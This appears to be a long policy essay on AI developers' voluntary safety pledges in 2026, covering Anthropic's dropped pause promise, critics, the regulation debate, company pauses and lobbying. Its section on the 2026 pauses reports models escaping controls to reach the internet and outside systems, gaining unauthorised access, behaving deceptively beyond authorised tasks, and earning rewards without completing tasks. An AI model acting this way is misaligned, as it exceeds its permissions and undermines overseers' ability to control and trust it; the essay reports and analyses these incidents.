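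Anthropic had promised to have the safeguards or stop, and the word "impossible" applies only to the safeguards, because it was always able to stop. Karnofsky's defence therefore depends on his further claim that stopping would bring little public benefit. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This is the companies' main argument again, so settling the charge of a broken promise requires deciding whether one company's restraint helps.

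The runner's analogy is also weak because a runner who misses a personal best still finishes the race, while a developer that improves its security but still falls short may have its model stolen. Mowshowitz doubts that fear of missing a published goal will push Anthropic as hard as fear of having to stop. Karnofsky calls this an open question, though he is fairly optimistic. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone in the company knew which goals its leaders had publicly endorsed, and the new one keeps that feature.

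### Whether dropping the promise weakens the pressure for a law

The critics argue that Anthropic gave up a source of pressure for regulation when it didn't keep its promise. If it had kept the promise, it might one day have had to stop, and its investors and customers would then have had a strong interest in a law that made rivals stop too. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue against him, because when a company commits to less, legislators have fewer existing practices to write into law.

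Karnofsky thinks the effect on regulators could go either way. They might conclude that companies' safety recommendations are empty, since the companies don't plan to follow them unilaterally. Or they might conclude that they can't leave the problem to companies and that transparency rules aren't enough. He considers both conclusions mostly true, and would rather send an accurate message than make sacrifices to maintain a misleading one.

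Critics reply that a company that believes the second conclusion should say so loudly and publicly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would build it worse has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei's closest approach to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. Mowshowitz similarly complained in April that Anthropic's leaders had rarely said plainly how bad the situation was or called for the policies whose absence they regretted.

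Part of this criticism is now out of date. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed calls for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. In November 2026 Amodei also asked lawmakers for mandatory risk assessments of internal training runs, independent audits and a limit on the use of AI to build more capable AI. Nolan reports that Amodei suggested making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model for that purpose. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day wait itself. These requests are firmer than those Anthropic made when it dropped the promise nine months earlier.

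### The coalition against Anthropic

The broadest attack is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the coalition that published it. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

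*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's three main charges include the loss of the unilateral promise to pause and Anthropic's presentation of self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Tegmark, Soares, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart.

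Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it to the press, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word better fits the October 2024 footnote, a change Anthropic left out of its list of notable revisions.

The statement also doesn't call for a law. Its signatories could hardly have agreed on one, since they range from people who want to halt AI development to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, says they "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. The list of names is therefore good evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of support for any particular limit.

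Anthropic's supporters can answer that the campaign singles out the company with the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+ to OpenAI's C. But both companies received a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and outscoring weak competitors does not show that a company is safe. The signatories say they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company.

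Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, agrees with much of the company's view of competitive pressure. He doesn't believe Anthropic is cutting corners now, but he fears that competition could eventually push even a careful developer to accept greater risks. Anthropic concludes from the same pressure that it must stay at the frontier. On the day Anthropic's shares were listed, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on self-improving AI.

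### Who should set the pace

Karpf sees the broken promise as a symptom of letting companies decide how fast to develop AI. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals for pacing that development all benefit Anthropic and are "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way".

Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid that much by people invested in Anthropic would not be independent, and that evaluators paid a fifth of it would soon apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company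 Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit it.

A defender of Amodei could say that evaluators without legal powers still find things outsiders would otherwise miss, and that Amodei now wants the law to require such evaluators. This answers part of Karpf's objection but leaves the problem of who pays the evaluators. A law could address that by having a public body choose them and charge the companies. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more under its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

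### The case for voluntary frameworks

Others deny that binding rules are overdue. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race the United States had to win, and told agencies to look for rules that hindered AI. The White House has since asked more of developers, but only through voluntary agreements.

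Those who think binding rules are not needed argue first that the danger of a model is hard to measure. A regulator that wants to ban models above a certain level of danger needs a test that reliably identifies them, and even Anthropic's long laboratory trial of biological risk was inconclusive. They argue that voluntary frameworks let companies discover which thresholds work before a legislature fixes them. Thomas gives a good version of this argument, although he works at Anthropic and regrets the failure of the first approach. He says that if a voluntary policy turns out badly, nobody has locked it into a law that provokes a backlash against safety.

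Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, adds that legislators often act on little evidence and seldom check the results. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives the example of bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes hourly, that they are talking to an AI. The reminders might not work, and might even teach people to ignore important notices. Many such laws lack a sunset clause, a provision that makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Many also define AI in ways that may not fit next year's systems.

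Both points have fairly strong replies. Weak tests are as much a problem for a company judging its own model as for a regulator, and the company has more reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. A law can also require outside access and reporting without setting a required test score. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 partly because it preserves "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures" (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). The EU combines general duties with a separate code that is easier to update. Frazier's own remedies (sunset clauses and better data) would improve binding rules rather than replace them.

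Frazier is also less opposed to frontier regulation than his examples suggest. He distinguishes very powerful AI from "Boring AI", wants most Boring AI left unregulated, and would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Because he requires proof, a government following his standard would have to wait when tests are ambiguous, whereas Anthropic's old policy required the company to act as if its model were dangerous.

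Another argument is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Lawyers, audits and reports cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they cost Google. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them, and warns that vague safety standards could concentrate power. Vance suggested that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The coalition against Anthropic likewise calls the regulation Anthropic sought self-serving.

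Much of the objection does not apply to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because most of their duties fall only on large developers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model does not train a model that these laws cover. The objection would be stronger against a requirement to license every large training run, because a well-funded newcomer might need a licence before it had any revenue.

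Mistral, the leading French developer, makes a related complaint about safety standards in general. It releases its models' weights so that customers can add their own safeguards, and it told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises this approach. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is a risk. This objection applies to a few companies' private frameworks as much as to a law.

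Supporters of voluntary frameworks can cite Mistral's score against advocates of regulation. The Future of Life Institute ranked the company last in its July 2026 safety index, although Mistral is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules for frontier AI. But the index came out a month before the European Commission could fine anyone under those rules, and Mistral is only one company.

Finally, opponents of binding rules argue that a national limit would give China the lead, because it would slow only American developers. The American lead is short enough for this to matter. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026. In October, Constantin reports, it said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, which puts the gap on that one skill at about eight months. A rule that delayed each American model by three months would shorten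 that gap by more than a third.

How much time a company would lose depends on the rule. A duty to publish a risk assessment would set it back days or weeks, while a ban on training until RAND level 4 security is in place might set it back a year or more. Better security would also make American models harder for Chinese agents to steal, so some limits could protect the American lead. The companies' answer to the danger of falling behind is an agreement that includes China, and such an agreement would need binding limits on both sides.

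### Why missing regulation would then be no excuse

If voluntary frameworks are the right instrument for now, companies have to keep them. A government that declines to legislate because companies are managing the risk has a strong interest in their continuing to manage it. On this view, leaving the matter to companies was a reasonable decision, so Anthropic cannot treat the missing law as a failure that releases it from its promise. Frazier's position implies this conclusion, though Frazier wrote a month before Anthropic dropped the promise and does not discuss that decision.

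Anthropic has a good reply, and Frazier's own essay supports it. Frazier approves of Amodei's principle that governments should intervene where markets fail, including where companies face a collective action problem, and Anthropic says it faces one. Anyone who accepts the principle must then either show that competition does not push developers to cut safeguards or accept that a rule for all of them is justified.

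If a law that slowed American companies would help China, so would a company's promise to slow itself. Someone who rejects binding limits for this reason can still ask companies to keep promises that barely slow them, such as testing their models and publishing the results, but cannot consistently criticise Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause. The view that missing regulation is no excuse for dropping a safeguard is therefore more convincing for safeguards that take little time than for the pause.

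### The disputed facts

The companies, the critics who want firm limits, and the supporters of voluntary frameworks also disagree about values, such as who should bear the burden of proof. But much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- When a leading developer holds back, do its rivals speed up, follow its example or carry on as before? The companies fear the first, many critics hope for the second, and opponents of regulation expect Chinese developers to gain whatever American ones do.
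- Did the companies work for the binding rules whose absence they cite? Anthropic says it did, its critics accuse it of seeking rules that suited it, and opponents of regulation suspect any incumbent that asks for rules.
- Do voluntary frameworks lead to laws or delay them? Anthropic credits its framework with shaping laws in California, New York and the EU, while Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that such promises displaced tougher ones.
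- Can outsiders measure dangerous abilities well enough to enforce a threshold? Supporters of voluntary frameworks say not yet. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and Karpf doubts that they can do so without the force of law.
- How much time and money would a binding limit cost, and who would pay? The answer determines whether such a rule would burden start-ups or give up a meaningful part of the lead over China.

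## What happened when companies held back without a law

In August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training over safety concerns. Anthropic disclosed a similar pause two weeks later. OpenAI then halted work on its strongest models in September, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next one. No law required any of these decisions, so they are evidence of what a company can do while its rivals remain free to continue, and of what it loses by holding back.

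Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Incidents during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests on unreleased models | Several weeks for most training; some still paused on 31 August |
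| OpenAI, announced 18 August | An incident in July; Astra's possible Critical rating | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest planned run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An incident during training | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
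| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Training of its next model; general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | At least six weeks for training; no reported end date for the rest |

### OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet or out of other companies' systems. The August pause also happened because OpenAI, as it said on 7 August, could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

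OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many research tasks involving Astra that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development in response to safety concerns.

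OpenAI was partly keeping an if-then commitment, without a federal law or any known promise from a rival to slow down too. It did not announce that it was using its exception for careless competitors.

The commitment did not delay OpenAI for long, however. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that people used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so the delay had evidently not left the company short of customers. OpenAI has not yet had to keep a promise as demanding as the kind Anthropic worried about in February, which involved safeguards that might take years or that no company could build alone.

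The September pause was shorter but covered more of the company's work. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had tested the system for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training the model that had caused the incident.

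KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that work restarted on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training. OpenAI had decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

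While the pause was in force, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

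Giving up a nearly finished product is a larger sacrifice than pausing research for a few days. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers have little use for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

### Anthropic's pauses before November

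On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the two companies' positions a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks while it built a program to detect and block attempts to escape. The dates suggest that part of this pause was already under way when the company said it did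 not need one.

Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, after the model began earning rewards without properly completing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

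These decisions show that a leading company can withstand such interruptions. They show much less about how rivals respond, because a rival cannot react to a pause it doesn't know about. The August pauses also probably overlapped. OpenAI acted before Anthropic had disclosed anything, so its decision was unilateral, but neither company can have fallen far behind the other while both were slowing down.

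The US government did force one halt in 2026, using export controls rather than an AI safety law. According to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended access to both three days later to comply with the Commerce Department's controls. It restored access on 1 July. The halt lasted 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's main pauses.

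### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic announced its largest step on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

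Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the hold on releases as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. Amodei wrote that the main purpose of the hold was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

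That hold was at most three weeks old, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A hold on release also costs a company sales but may not slow its research, since its staff can still use the unreleased model. In August, as Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic's Risk Report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended only for internal use. The delays to training and internal deployment therefore matter more for the pace of AI development.

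Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Researchers can keep using the previous model during this period, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

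Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a frontier model every five months, that would be two-fifths to three-fifths of the cycle, while 14 days would be about a tenth. He says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

Nolan reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

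### Whether the delay applied Anthropic's own policy

Less than three weeks before this announcement, Anthropic had disclosed in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which could have obliged it to delay. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Earlier that month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

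The threshold matters because Appendix A of the policy requires Anthropic to delay when it is in the lead. A model that speeds up research enough to meet the threshold appears to count as highly capable, and the appendix applies even if Anthropic only expects to have such a model soon. The remaining condition was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

Anthropic does not appear to have said that this condition was met. Amodei calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral actions" and presents them as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. He says Anthropic delayed training "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The accounts by Nolan, Lotz and The Straits Times do not mention Appendix A.

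The terms of the delay also differ from those in Appendix A, which would require Anthropic to wait until there was a strong argument about catastrophic risk or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Amodei instead gave a provisional date in January and made any extension depend on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

The delay therefore looks like a free choice. Anthropic may well have lacked clear evidence about its competitors. But if it considered the duty to delay and decided it did not apply, it has not publicly explained why, as far as is known. Outsiders cannot tell whether the main remaining commitment to delay was irrelevant in November or whether Anthropic met it without saying so. A free choice is also easier to reverse, because Anthropic could begin training in January without first making the argument the appendix requires.

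### How rivals, investors and critics responded

If the companies' argument is right, when one developer slows down, others will take advantage. There was no public sign of this in the autumn of 2026. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Cheng (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry on 12 September.

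On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Lotz reports no matching delay by OpenAI.

Amodei thinks rivals might copy a careful company's safety practices because those practices help it recruit. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the careful company leads the field.

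Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, saw something similar after the August pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety, she wrote, but neither wanted to slow down so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival. They were then the only leading developers to have disclosed a pause, although employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the same open letter on pacing.

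No rival visibly sped up, but that is weak evidence that none did. A rival could move staff or computing power into a faster project without announcing it, and the result might not reach the public for months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about six weeks after news of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, but companies plan such releases well in advance.

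According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts their competitive position. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company is known to have published an estimate of the revenue or the lead it lost. Forlini reports experts' estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July incident, but those estimates cover the investigation, not a pause.

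Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November. This counts against the idea that investors punish any restraint, but it is hard to know why the shares rose. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of technical strength. The shares had also fallen below their initial price the week before, and a six-week delay in training has little effect on the products a company already sells.

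Restraint can also help a company keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left.

Supporters of the August pause saw it as a useful precedent. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. According to the technology site tbreak, Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but cautioned that the details and follow-through mattered.

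Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the August pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought that serious preventive controls were still missing. A longer voluntary pause would not resolve his concerns about who makes these decisions and who can check them.

Others doubted that the companies were doing much. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a centre on technology and democracy at Cambridge, described OpenAI's announcement as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' precautions can succeed without government supervision. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* welcomed the pauses as a start, but suggested that the companies could pose as champions of safety without taking much initiative. OpenAI did halt its strongest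 models and shelve a product, so its restraint went beyond publicity. Neff's question about supervision is harder to dismiss, because no public authority decided when either company could resume.

### Slowing down and stopping

In February, Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved. By the end of November, two companies had slowed down alone. OpenAI halted its most capable models in September, when no rival is known to have paused, and Anthropic postponed its next model without waiting for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Congress to act.

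These episodes are evidence only about short pauses. One of OpenAI's two main pauses lasted two weeks and the other at most eleven days. Anthropic held back for six weeks, less than a fifth of the roughly eight months by which its Mythos models led the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at exploiting software flaws. A developer that was already behind would have less time to spare, though its pause would also have less effect on the frontier.

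OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices than Anthropic's November delay. A company that has just found a flaw in its controls has strong reasons to stop and fix it, including the risk of harming more outsiders and being sued. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, but its critics had publicly attacked its safety record less than two weeks earlier, so it had a reputation to repair.

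Anthropic's 14-day wait is some of the best evidence for the companies' side. It is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei recommends, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, the gap roughly indicates how much more restraint a common rule could produce. A critic could reply that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay, so it could have tried a longer one.

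Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore accepts that a company can stop, but objects that stopping would do more harm than good. Whether that is true depends on how much risk rivals would add in response, which can't be measured from pauses this short.

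In its August account, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which requires coordination between industry and government. Every voluntary pause in 2026 was pacing within a company. A harder test of voluntary restraint could come in January, if Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safeguards and a rival has released a stronger model in the meantime.

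## Whether the companies sought the rules they say are missing

Anthropic is the only leading developer known to have cited a lack of regulation when it loosened its framework, so its record matters most. It backed state laws on frontier AI and opposed attempts to override them. But in the two years before it dropped its promise to pause, it mostly sought disclosure rules, which would not have stopped a careless rival. In June 2026, four months after dropping the promise, it began to campaign for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI, Google and Meta have weaker records because all three opposed a California bill that would have limited releases.

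Companies that say they support regulation can mean very different things. Anthropic has complained that the least careful developers set the pace, and a rule that can stop a release would do more to address that than a disclosure law would. The effect of a federal law would also depend on how it treats state laws. A federal minimum would let California or New York demand more, while a federal ceiling would override their stricter rules. A company that wins a weak federal ceiling could end up with fewer duties than it has now.

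### Washington and Brussels in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Two months later Amodei told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests, some of them run by outsiders, before release. Both men were asking for rules that could stop a release, but no such bill was close to passing, so the requests carried little risk for their companies.

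OpenAI sought lighter regulation in Europe while the EU was drafting a binding law. The draft AI Act imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and in a 2022 paper for EU officials OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. *TIME* obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported on it a month after Altman's testimony. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the main duties should fall on businesses that put general-purpose models to risky uses rather than on the models' developers.

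The EU kept binding duties for the developers, despite a late attempt by France, Germany and Italy to replace them with codes of conduct. When the code of practice came out in July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to sign it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### California's SB 1047

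SB 1047 was the closest American law came to an if-then commitment. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very expensive model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe. It would also have required a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits.

In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support California's SB 1047 only if the legislature amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing precautions beforehand, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It also opposed a new state agency to oversee frontier models. The legislature made many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

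OpenAI wrote to the bill's author on the same day to oppose it. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI for national security reasons. It also said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta opposed the bill too, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

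Anthropic therefore helped weaken the state's power under the bill to act before a disaster, then gave the amended bill hesitant support. This was still more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta gave. Anthropic later regretted the lack of common limits, but in 2024, when it had an unusually good chance to argue for some, Amodei told the governor he was unsure about the bill.

### Disclosure laws and the attempts to override them

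After the veto, California's legislators turned to a disclosure bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI's position is less clear. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI has supported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, says OpenAI originally opposed it. In August 2025 Lehane had written to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, a request that was neither clear support nor clear opposition.

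New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 could have stopped the release of a model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it defined key terms too broadly and could impose large fines for technical violations. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the disclosure law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

The companies differed more sharply over federal preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal rules that would override what they called a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to agree to the ban.

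Amodei opposed the ban on state AI laws in *The New York Times* in June 2025, calling it too blunt and objecting to blocking state laws without federal rules to replace them. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead, and was willing to let it supersede state laws.

| Measure | Could it stop a release? | Support | Opposition or attempts to weaken it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, after release | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed its code in 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties; Meta refused to sign the code | In force |
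| California SB 1047 | Yes | Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | No; it would have blocked state rules | Lobbyists for Google, Meta and others | Anthropic | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | No | Anthropic; OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI asked for other ways to comply | Signed, September 2025 |
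| New York RAISE Act | Yes as passed; no as amended | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the final version | Anthropic criticised the earlier text | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Anthropic, OpenAI | None known from the leading developers | Enacted, July 2026 |

Supporters of preemption tried again in December 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House and its allies in Congress relaunched the effort in June 2026.

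### Political money

Lobbying disclosures show how much companies spend and which bills they discuss with officials, but not which side they take. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $720,000 and Meta more than $24 million. Election spending is better evidence of their positions, because the two main election-spending networks have opposite aims.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, began in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded the group. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) put the group's planned spending for the year at $125 million. It had raised more than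 $75 million by June, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). At the end of that month it had $31.5 million left, after moving $20 million to two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic has funded the opposing network, Public First. It gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the non-profit said it had raised over $80 million by 30 June. Anthropic's February donation was at most a quarter of that total. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

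Anthropic (2026) says that its two donations to Public First Action pay for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence an election. Bloomberg Government described the first donation as going to a group that backs congressional candidates. Both accounts can be true, because Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, and a donation that covers its policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

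Anthropic made the first donation public twelve days before it dropped its promise to pause, which is good evidence that it was working for regulation at the time. But it now describes that donation's aims as maintaining safeguards, keeping America's lead in AI and demanding transparency from developers. The non-profit opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", a position that would allow a federal limit on state laws if the safeguards were good enough.

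Fortune (2026) cites a late-June count of $22 million in spending by groups that favour lighter rules and nearly $28 million by groups that favour safety rules. Sledge found that the two networks together put $50.7 million into the primaries. They spent more than two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, on the race of one congressional candidate in New York City, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First supported him, and he lost.

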